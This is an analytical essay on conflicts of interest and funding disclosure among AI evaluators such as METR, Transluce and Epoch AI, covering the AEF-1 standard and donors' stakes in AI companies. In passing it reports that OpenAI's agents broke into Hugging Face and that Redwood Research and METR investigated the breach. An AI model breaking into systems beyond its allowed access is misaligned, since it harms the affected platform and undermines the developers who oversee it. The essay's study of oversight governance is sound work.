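METR names about 17 sources of support on its website and adds that there are "many others". The named sources include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute (a British government body), employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and individual donors such as Dylan Field.

This list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one donor. The Packard Foundation, for example, might have given $10 million or $100,000. The list also has no dates, so readers can't tell whether a donor gave shortly before METR published a particular assessment. It also doesn't show whether METR has ever taken money from employees of AI companies. METR refuses such gifts today, but it was open to some of them when Barnes appealed for donations in 2025.

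METR's donor list includes several intermediaries, such as pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose "recommendations" METR credits. METR doesn't name the people whose money reached it this way.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organisation secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from "a diverse group" of funders. It names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, but gives no amount for any of them. The group may well be diverse, but the announcement could have named the same five even if Coefficient Giving had supplied 96% of the money, as it did with Epoch's listed gifts.

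A commitment also differs from annual revenue because funders may pay it over several years. If FAR.AI's funders paid the whole $30 million within a year, its 10% cap would let it earn about $3 million from AI developers that year. If they spread the payments evenly over three years and FAR.AI had no other income, the cap would be about $1 million a year.

### METR's award through the Audacious Project

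METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

The award was about one and a quarter times METR's 2024 revenue and about twice its spending that year. METR's tax return for 2024 shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

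The return's summary figures don't show how much of METR's 2024 revenue came from the Audacious Project. The award was larger than that year's revenue, so METR can't have recorded all of it in 2024. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets goals for 2027, so the work was due to last several years. If METR received the money evenly over 2025, 2026 and 2027, it would get about $5.7 million a year, or roughly 70% of what it spent in 2024. Losing that income would have seriously harmed METR, but it would matter much less now because METR has $71 million in recent commitments, four times the size of the award.

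The return shows no income from services in 2024, which supports METR's claim that no AI company was paying it for evaluations. This does not rule out grants from companies, which would be counted among the contributions that made up 99.7% of METR's revenue.

Canary's donors are harder to identify. The Audacious Project brings together philanthropists and foundations, and METR names six of them, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but does not attribute any of the $38 million to them. The Audacious Project's description of Canary names no donors either. This could matter because Bill Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, Scott's comes from Amazon shares, and Transluce's policy counts both companies as AI developers. Based on the published information, either the Gates Foundation or Scott could have paid for most of Canary or none of it.

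### Transluce's percentages

Transluce received no money directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. A list of donor names wouldn't show these shares. All of these gifts were unrestricted, meaning that the donors didn't tie the money to a particular project.

Transluce's percentages include every gift from Anthropic employees, however small. A list like Epoch's would omit an Anthropic engineer who gave $50,000, because the gift is below the threshold. It would name one who gave $100,000, but readers would have to look up where the donor worked. Fifty Anthropic engineers might together supply a third of an evaluator's income without the list showing any connection to the company.

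Transluce's published figures show that it got more than five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's. A sceptical reader might keep that in mind if Transluce reported that an Anthropic model was safer than an OpenAI one. The figures don't show that Transluce favours anyone, and few evaluators would volunteer numbers that look this awkward.

The percentages don't show how many people gave or whether one gift made up most of the total. If Transluce's revenue in 2025 had been $7 million, the Anthropic share would have been $2.24 million. That could be 112 people giving $20,000 each, or one person giving $2 million and 20 others giving $12,000 each. In the first case, losing any one donor would hardly matter, and it would be very hard for anyone to organise the donors against Transluce. In the second, Transluce would have reason to worry about annoying the largest donor, who might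 also be senior enough to influence its access to Anthropic's models.

The $7 million is only an illustration, because Transluce's policy gives no total for 2025. Its first tax return, republished by Siviq, shows revenue of $6.9 million for the seven months to December 2024, with the donors' names withheld. In an appeal apparently written around the end of 2025, Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year. If its 2025 revenue was between those two figures, Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million to $3.5 million, and OpenAI employees gave $0.4 million to $0.7 million.

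According to the same appeal, earned revenue made up about 20% of Transluce's funding. If that figure refers to 2025, none of it can have been fees from AI developers. Transluce had also carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It must have had other customers, including the EU AI Office, for which it works as a contractor. If the 20% and the 38% both describe 2025, about 42% of Transluce's revenue came from other sources, presumably mostly other donors, whom its policy doesn't name.

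Yearly percentages also go out of date. In November 2026, when Transluce signed its agreement to embed evaluators at OpenAI, its latest published figures were for 2025. Gifts from either company's staff in the months before the agreement would not be in those figures, although Transluce's policy requires it to disclose relevant funding when it publishes findings about a system.

### What a complete disclosure would contain

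A complete disclosure would combine these formats. It would give the name, amount, date and share of the year's revenue for each source of money, put a value on in-kind support, and identify the original source of any money that came through an intermediary.

| Item | Epoch AI | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Donors of $70,000 or more, and most clients | Many donors | Not in its policy |
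| Amount | Most listed gifts, but no contracts | Only the Audacious Project award | No |
| Date | Month for gifts, year for contracts | Only the Audacious Project award | Year |
| Share of revenue | No | No | For AI developers and their employees |
| Value of in-kind support | None stated | No, though it acknowledges free tokens | No, though it discloses credits in research that uses them |
| Source behind an intermediary | For some donor-advised funds | No | Not in its policy |

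Some of this would be difficult to publish. Donors may want to stay anonymous, particularly if they work at a company that the evaluator might criticise. An evaluator could withhold the donor's name but publish their employer and the size of the gift, and could group small gifts as Transluce does. Clients may object to publishing exact fees, and Epoch says there are company secrets it can't reveal. But a range such as "$100,000 to $250,000" would reveal little and still let readers judge whether a contract was large enough to matter.

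Free tokens are hard to value because a company's list price is probably well above its cost of supplying them. The list price is still the more useful figure here, because it shows roughly what the evaluator would have to pay if the company withdrew the tokens, and so how much the evaluator depends on them.

Money that comes through intermediaries is the hardest to trace, since an evaluator may not know whose money it is getting. For instance, Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Epoch's list doesn't show this. Epoch lists Aschenbrenner's $200,000 gift as "awarded via Manifund", which leaves it unclear whether he supplied the money or only chose where it went.

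Epoch names Jaan Tallinn as a donor and gives the amount ($600,000), the month (January 2025) and the route, a donor-advised fund. The entry leaves out only the share of revenue, which would be about 6% if Epoch's $10.3 million is the right total to divide by.

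## Conflict statements in evaluation reports and the AEF-1 standard

Donor lists and yearly revenue figures describe an evaluator as a whole, so they can't show whether someone who tested a particular model used to work for its developer, or whether the developer could have blocked the report. Evaluators have to disclose these details in each report, and since December 2025 they have had a shared standard for doing so.

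### What AEF-1 requires

The standard's full title is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, which now has twelve member organisations, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Three of its clauses concern independence and conflicts of interest:

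- Clause 2.2, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Clause 2.3, in Transluce's summary, requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy covering their independent evaluations.
- Clause 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Questions in the checklist cover particular ties, such as staff who also work for the company.

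Clause 2.2 rules out control, which is much narrower than payment. For example, Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and the policy allows it to sell evaluations to AI developers. The word "exercise" narrows the clause further. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer, which has never asked for anything in return. The evaluator could truthfully report that the developer exercised no control, even though it would probably hesitate to publish something that might end the relationship. Someone could argue that dependence on that scale is already a form of financial control, but the evaluator completes the checklist, so it would have to reach that conclusion about itself.

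The effect of clause 2.3 depends on the policy each evaluator writes. If a developer paid for an evaluation, Transluce requires the developer to disclose this too, including when it uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator or its own internal governance rules. This rule is useful because many people see an evaluation only in a company's summary, which could easily omit the original report's conflict statement.

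Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and it includes a set of questions about specific ties. An evaluator can answer "No" to every question and still have a conflict that none of them covers. Most of the dispute over AEF-1 is about whether evaluators will treat the questions as examples of what they must disclose or as the complete list.

### METR's test for a conflict

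METR promises to mitigate or disclose its conflicts of interest. Under its full policy, something counts as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who was told everything would trust the assessment materially less.

This test is demanding in some ways because it doesn't require proof that a tie biased the work and isn't limited to a list of relationships. A sibling at the company or a half-serious conversation about a job could count, even though neither is employment or equity. The word "materially" excludes trivial ties, such as a pension fund that owns a few shares in Google's parent company.

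METR's own staff have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think. They work in a small field where it is normal to have friends at Anthropic and to have worked at OpenAI, so such ties may seem less important to them than to an accountant. METR evidently believed it could disclose its staff's social ties and still do a credible assessment, while Gyges took the same disclosure as a reason for distrust. A reasonable-outsider test can't settle that disagreement, because each side can claim that a reasonable outsider would agree with it.

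Evaluators could reduce the problem by having a small panel of actual outsiders, say an auditor, a medical journal editor and a retired judge, read the full list of staff ties before an assessment starts and decide who should step aside. This would cost very little. The panel would need to see names and personal details, but not the developer's secrets.

### What METR disclosed about its work at Anthropic

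METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of report-level disclosure because METR had unusual access and the subject was commercially important. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

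The work took about 28 person-weeks. METR's donors paid for the staff, and Anthropic paid for at least some of the computing. Anthropic's contribution seems a fairly minor conflict, since METR is unlikely to soften a report to save the cost of analysing some data.

The staff disclosure is more troubling. Bak-Coleman points out, citing METR's own report, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 question about employment covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", and METR answered "No". That answer was correct because the question doesn't cover job talks, but METR's broader disclosure revealed the conflict.

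How much the job talks matter depends on that person's role, since someone who wrote the main conclusions could have influenced far more of the report than someone who checked spreadsheets. A disclosure that gave the person's role and said when the talks began would help readers judge how much they matter. Embedding also makes this kind of conflict more likely, because evaluators who spend eleven weeks with a company's researchers will get to know the people who make hiring decisions.

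Even with a complete disclosure, readers wouldn't know which way to adjust the result. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a high estimate might have pleased investors, but it might also have alarmed regulators. It's hard to say whether an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would have preferred a high or low estimate. METR had plenty of room for judgement, since Bot Mutiny reports that its estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis.

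### Who could change or block the text

A conflict statement can also cover the company's power over the report, which may matter more than any payment. METR's arrangements with Anthropic changed considerably during 2026.

METR staff had less protection when they reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

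This disclosure is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show whether there were others. A company could commission ten reviews under a veto, block the three harshest and allow the other seven through unchanged. All seven could include a truthful statement that the company made no redactions, and readers would still have a misleadingly favourable picture. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. An evaluator could address the problem by announcing each review when it begins, so that people would notice if one never appeared.

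Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and expected later work to have different terms. For the November assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic did make redactions, and explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

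METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much more useful than a general statement that some material is missing, because a reader can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. The table has limits, though, because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Heavy redaction can be a sign that an evaluator saw something important, so the lack of redactions in the October review doesn't mean it was more independent than the November assessment, which had many. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and presumably saw far less that Anthropic would want to hide.

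### Past jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman published a detailed critique of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. An earlier post, in November, had traced the Forum members' ties to AI companies and billionaire-funded charities. People involved in the Forum's project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and the December critique answers them. Its general complaint is that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to the authors' own work. By comparison, the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes up about a page.

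The first specific objection is that the word "simultaneously" in the question about staff leaves out recent employment. An evaluator who resigned from OpenAI on a Friday could test an OpenAI model the following Monday and answer "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before a paper's submission.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks at Anthropic:

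- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI to join METR, which credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. The report evaluated OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the recent job there.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, the company's own safety report on that model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models behave in conversations about mental health, which evaluated GPT-4o.

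Cunningham's move was public, so METR wasn't hiding it. But a reader would have learned of it only by looking up each contributor's career, which hardly anyone will do. Hewitt's case is closer to reviewing one's own work, although persuasion and mental health are different subjects. Neither example is evidence that anyone changed a result.

This criticism of the checklist is correct. The best defence of AEF-1 is its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job that ended six months earlier, but someone filling in a form is likely to answer only the questions on it. The Frontier Risk Report seems to be an example, at least as far as the checklist is concerned.

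It would also be easy to fix. The *PNAS* rule requires disclosure but still lets an author with a recent tie publish, so a similar look-back period wouldn't exclude any of the few people who know how to test frontier models. METR could have kept Cunningham on the project and added one sentence of disclosure. Job offers would need a separate question, because a rule about the previous 48 months doesn't cover a job that someone hopes to start in the future.

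Having a disclosure period matters more than its length. An evaluator who left a developer in September 2025 would stop disclosing the job in September 2026 under a 12-month rule and in September 2029 under the *PNAS* rule. The longer period seems better suited to people who have left AI companies, because they may keep shares for years and disclosure takes almost no effort.

### Control by a competitor

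Clause 2.2 mentions only the company under test. Bak-Coleman observes that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaching the clause. Clause 2.4 would still require the evaluator to disclose any stake the competitor held.

Goodfire is an example of what AEF-1 permits. It agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small investor in a startup often has little say in how the company is run.

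The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guideline panels. A panel member's tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline discusses. Members with relevant ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could copy this rule fairly easily. For example, a researcher with a stake in Anthropic could help design tests of an OpenAI model and explain technical points, while colleagues decided what the results meant.

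That would reduce bias, but it wouldn't protect confidential information. An embedded evaluator may see a company's unreleased models and research plans, which would be very valuable to a competitor. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse an evaluator that Anthropic controlled, even if it trusted the evaluator's judgement. Companies will therefore probably avoid the worst cases of competitor control out of self-interest, at least while they can choose their own evaluators. If a law required them to admit evaluators, the rule would matter more.

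The Forum's September open letter already goes further than clause 2.2. Its signatories oppose any frontier AI company owning or governing embedded evaluators. That would cover competitors, although it isn't obvious that a small stake counts as ownership.

### Family, friends and the next invitation

AEF-1 appears to cover shares that an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant owns directly. It covers other personal ties much less. In Bak-Coleman's parable of the siblings, the evaluator gives his shares in the company to his sister, who still works there. Almost anyone would want to know about this, but no specific question in the checklist would reveal it.

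The parable shows a real gap, but it is difficult to write disclosure questions about personal ties. Friendship comes in degrees and, unlike employment, isn't a matter of record. An evaluator who had to list every acquaintance at Anthropic might produce a page of names that was no use to readers. Evaluators also have a fair claim to some privacy, particularly about former partners. A workable compromise would be for them to disclose whether they have close relatives, partners or housemates at the company or its competitors, without naming them. Assessments could describe friendships in general terms, much as METR has done with its staff's social ties.

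Bak-Coleman's next objection, that AEF-1 can't address the influence of wanting future access, is probably the hardest to answer. Disclosure does little here because nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back, and readers would soon skip a sentence that appeared in every report.

Terms of access vary, and evaluators could disclose them. An evaluator whose access the company can withdraw at any moment has much more reason to soften its criticism than one with a two-year agreement that the company can end only for a security breach. A report could give the length of the agreement, the grounds on which the company can end it, and whether the company has already promised access to its next model. These are facts about a contract, so an evaluator could report them accurately without examining its own motives.

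### Donors who own shares

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The siblings' father in the parable, whose charity funds the evaluator, would be such a donor if he invested in the company. Clause 2.2 doesn't apply to him because he isn't the company, and no checklist question covers what a donor owns.

An evaluator could still disclose such a stake under its general duty, but the duty is harder to apply here than to past jobs. Evaluators can ask their own staff about their careers and shares, but they have no right to inspect a donor's portfolio. An evaluator with forty donors would have to write to all of them, and some would decline to answer. It could therefore leave a large conflict out of its report without knowing it existed.

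Medical practice offers less guidance on funders' shareholdings. The *PNAS* and heart-association rules that Bak-Coleman cites for past jobs and competitors concern the ties of the people who write the paper or sit on the panel. They would cover a researcher who owned $20,000 of shares, but would have to be extended to cover a foundation that paid the researcher's salary and owned $200 million of shares in the same company. The case for extending them is stronger in AI evaluation than in most of medicine, because a few donors with large stakes supply much of the money.

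A practical rule could cover only large donors and known stakes. For each report, an evaluator would name any donor who supplied more than, say, 10% of the previous year's income, ask whether that donor had a direct stake in the company under test or a competitor, and publish the answer or the refusal to answer. Many evaluators would need to contact only a few people, and donors who valued the evaluator's credibility would have a reason to cooperate.

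### Who enforces the standard

AEF-1 differs from medical journals' disclosure rules in who writes and applies it, which may matter more than any single clause. Journal editors write their rules and apply them to authors, and they can refuse to publish a paper whose authors won't disclose their interests. Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and METR and Transluce publish reports on their own websites, so no editor would send back an incomplete checklist.

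The Forum could review its members' checklists, but its members are close to one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. The AI companies are in a better position to enforce AEF-1, since they could refuse access to evaluators that don't meet it, but they would have little reason to insist on rules about harsh findings or hidden redactions. Regulators may end up enforcing the standard. For now, enforcement depends largely on critics who compare the checklists with people's careers.

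### Barring shares or describing the audit

In 2026, researchers who set out a framework for auditing frontier AI companies proposed a firmer rule, which would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. Under that rule, a reader wouldn't have to estimate how much $50,000 of shares might have influenced the lead auditor.

The rule is narrow in other respects. It sensibly restricts the person with the most influence over the conclusions, but several people on an evaluation team may be able to tilt the result. Apollo Research's rule on financial interests is broader because it covers the whole team. A ban that covers only the audited company would also let someone with $400,000 of OpenAI shares lead an audit of Anthropic. The rule also has no effect on donors.

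Owners of shares in private companies often can't sell them whenever they like, which makes compliance harder. A former OpenAI employee who wanted to comply might have to wait for the company to allow a sale, and would have to stay off OpenAI audits until then. This is inconvenient, but it affects only one company's audits at a time, and a reasonably large team should be able to find another leader. The problem will shrink if more AI companies list on the stock market.

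Audit cards, which another group of researchers proposed in 2025, rely on disclosure instead. A card is a structured summary that accompanies an evaluation, with context such as who the auditors are, what access they had, how they did the work and who reviewed it. It would list conflicts of interest alongside other factors that affect how much a reader should trust the result. For METR's November assessment, a card could show the eleven weeks of access, the free tokens, the evaluator's job talks and the redactions together.

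An equity ban works best for conflicts that are easy to define and that evaluators can reasonably avoid. A card could complement the ban by covering ties that no rule could sensibly prohibit, such as friendships or a job that ended two years ago. It can also disclose more than yes-or-no questions do. METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment while a member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic. If the form had instead asked for a description of each evaluator's past, present and prospective work for AI companies, METR would have had to mention the talks.

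## What funders disclose on their grant pages and in their conflict policies

Evaluators have no right to inspect their donors' portfolios, but donors could disclose their holdings themselves, most obviously on the funder's website beside each grant to an evaluator. The most important case is Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures. The couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference website on AI safety and its funders.

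### Coefficient Giving's rules for its staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of an internal document that applies to all its team members. Under its definition, a team member has a conflict of interest when their "private interests" clash, or seem to clash, with their work for Coefficient. The most detailed rules are for grant investigators, the staff who research and recommend grants:

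1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports them financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. They must update it at least once a year.
2. Coefficient's lawyers review the list, consult the leadership, and recommend a remedy for each conflict. The mildest is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer assess it, and the strongest is for the investigator to withdraw.
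3. At the start of an investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

Coefficient chooses a remedy based on how intense the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether it has a reasonable alternative reviewer. The last factor can be a problem for grants to evaluators, because the field is so small that the few people who could judge such a grant may all have friends at the organisation. Coefficient could then apply its mildest remedies to reviewers with the closest ties.

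All of this disclosure is internal. An investigator whose close friend works at an evaluator has to tell Coefficient's lawyers, but the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

The policy summary also doesn't mention the main donors' investments, such as a $500 million stake in a company that an evaluator tests. Staff may not trade shares on Coefficient's restricted list, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, including gifts from evaluators. Tuna chairs Coefficient, so one could argue that the stake is one of the "private interests" in the definition. But the summary doesn't make clear whether the chair counts as a team member, and if she does, she would still only have to disclose the stake internally.

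The version on the website in August 2025, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, was longer and included examples. In one, an employee's spouse was an executive at a grantee. In another, the organisation bought its holiday gifts from a company that an employee's spouse owned. None of the examples involved a donor's investments, so the newer version hasn't dropped a rule about them. The newer version has added a section that discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards.

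Coefficient Giving announced on 22 October 2026 that any equity from its impact investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Coefficient will keep no financial interest in those companies, so if it made such an investment in Apollo Research, for example, it wouldn't profit from Apollo's success. This is a good rule, but it doesn't apply to shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought for themselves or through another vehicle.

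### How grant pages became shorter

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally wrote about most of its grants in depth. After that, it still did so for some grants, but no longer by default.

One of the long pages, on a $30 million grant to OpenAI, ends with a section called "Relationship disclosures" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). There, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was also about to join OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

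Open Philanthropy's page on the Apollo Research grant is typical of its later grant pages. It described the grant, of about $2.2 million, in three sentences. The donors' own page, Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support*, repeats the text almost word for word and dates the award to May 2024.

| Item | OpenAI page, March 2017 | Apollo Research page, May 2024 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $30 million over three years | $2,178,700 |
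| Purpose | General support, and a partnership with OpenAI | General support |
| The recipient | Its mission, and past disagreements with Open Philanthropy | One sentence on its work |
| Reasons for the grant | A long argument, including why the grant was so large | Only that it fits the focus area of AI risk |
| Recipient's reliance on the funder | Open Philanthropy "comfortable" with its share of OpenAI's funding | Nothing |
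| Plans for review | Informal yearly reviews, and a deeper one before any renewal | Nothing |
| Recipient's role in the text | OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication | Nothing |
| Personal ties | Two advisers who lived with Karnofsky, and the engagement | Nothing |
| Donors' investments in AI companies | Nothing | Nothing |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the OpenAI grant largely because that grant was so big and unusual, and the Apollo grant was smaller and more typical. The lack of a conflict note on the Apollo page doesn't show that anyone had a conflict. The older page unsurprisingly doesn't mention shares in OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit at the time.

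According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. It also removed most of the old ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the grant. An old grant page without a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that there was no conflict.

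Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, stopped naming most individuals who received grants in 2023, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that it wrote short summaries for most grants only "from 2012 through mid-2025". Each of its funds now has a database of grants instead.

"Mid-2025" seems to be approximate. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a summary of a grant dated September 2025, which gave FAR.AI $28,675,000 over three years to expand its research team and add a governance team, among other things. If the $30 million or more that FAR.AI announced for 2025 included this grant, Coefficient supplied as much as 95% of the total, or 82% if the total was $35 million.

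The end of the summaries is a loss because they could include details such as how long a grant lasted, which affects how soon an evaluator has to worry about renewal. It made little difference to conflict disclosures, which had mostly disappeared from the summaries eight years earlier. FAR.AI's grant works out at about $9.6 million a year, which is a much better guide to its dependence on Coefficient than the grant's total.

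### Delayed and unpublished grants

Coefficient Giving usually adds a grant to its database within a few months, though it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. If it made a grant to an evaluator in August and listed it in November, readers of an assessment the evaluator published in October could not yet find the grant in the database. The evaluator could inform those readers by disclosing the grant in the assessment.

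Coefficient omits a grant altogether only in rare cases, where publishing it could endanger the grantee, compromise its privacy, or make its work much less effective. Its older policy gave as examples charities in countries whose governments target them and grantees whose political opponents could use the information to prepare. These reasons would seldom apply to an AI safety evaluator, whose value depends on people trusting it. An evaluator that kept a large grant secret would look much worse when people found out than if it had disclosed the grant from the start.

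Coefficient says it "may" publish information about its contracts, particularly those that resemble grants, but it does not promise to. It could therefore pay an evaluator for research without the payment appearing in any database.

### Coefficient's public statements about its donors' wealth

Some of Coefficient Giving's other publications come close to disclosing what its money depends on. In December 2025, it reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient then explained that it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other funders, and that much of this money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It didn't name the assets. A reader in July 2026 might well have guessed that they included shares in AI companies,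 but couldn't have told which companies or whether Good Ventures owned the shares.

Interviews haven't supplied the missing disclosure either. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, from Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), Tuna described paying for evaluations of dangerous capabilities as part of Coefficient's AI work. She didn't mention owning part of Anthropic, whose models evaluators test, and the interviewer didn't ask. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) told Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it definitely wasn't, and that Coefficient didn't have "the same personal stakes" in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. That may be true of Berger and the staff, but it is hard to say of the main donors,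 who own part of Anthropic. The published interview, which Smith edited for length, doesn't mention their stake.

The same interview touches on Coefficient's grant of $36,566,000 in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse the breach. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient, whose main donors owned shares in Anthropic, was therefore funding an organisation that investigated Anthropic's largest rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but a sceptical reader at OpenAI would want to know about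 it.

Coefficient's donors are also becoming more varied. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If employees of AI companies start giving through Coefficient on a large scale, a note about Moskovitz and Tuna's shares won't be enough, because readers will also need to know which donor paid for each grant.

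### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn

The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects applications and runs a process that helps donors, chiefly Tallinn, decide where to give. It doesn't hold a large endowment. It discloses much more than Coefficient about how it chooses grants and whose money funds them.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them. Software combined these judgements into suggested amounts, which Tallinn could adjust. The announcement names nine of the recommenders. The other three chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check their ties. The announcement also shows how much each group of recommenders allotted to each applicant. For example, $307,000 of the $311,000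 recommended for SaferAI came from a group of three that included Mowshowitz, who has also written about evaluators' access to OpenAI.

The fund's table of grants also includes donors' names, which evaluators' own lists often omit. For 2026 it shows $104,000 for Epoch AI from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz, which together equal the $646,000 that Epoch lists as gifts from the fund. Most of that money therefore seems to have come from Moskovitz, whose foundation also supplies most of Coefficient's money.

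METR's 2026 entry lists $775,000 from Tallinn and a matching pledge of up to $1,426,000 more, which METR receives only if it raises money from other donors. One stated aim of these pledges is to make recipients more independent. The pledges probably help a little, since an evaluator with other donors is less exposed if Tallinn stops giving.

These entries don't mention that Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic. The table has columns for the source, recipient, amount, receiving charity and purpose, but none for the donor's investments. The entries for METR and SaferAI don't mention Anthropic at all, although both organisations assess it. A short biography on the fund's site does disclose that an engineer on its team is joining Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2026. That is useful to disclose, but Tallinn's investment matters far more.

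### Longview Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences

Less information is available about these two funders, and it is unclear whether either discloses any stakes in AI companies on its own pages. The evaluators' donor lists that mention them don't resolve this.

Longview and Schmidt Sciences would need different kinds of note. Longview would have to ask the donors to its pooled funds what they own and publish the largest donors' answers. Schmidt Sciences has a simpler task because its money comes from one couple, Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Many readers will know that Eric Schmidt used to run Google and may assume he still owns shares in its parent company, but they would have to guess at any investments in newer AI companies.

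### Whether every affected grant needs a note

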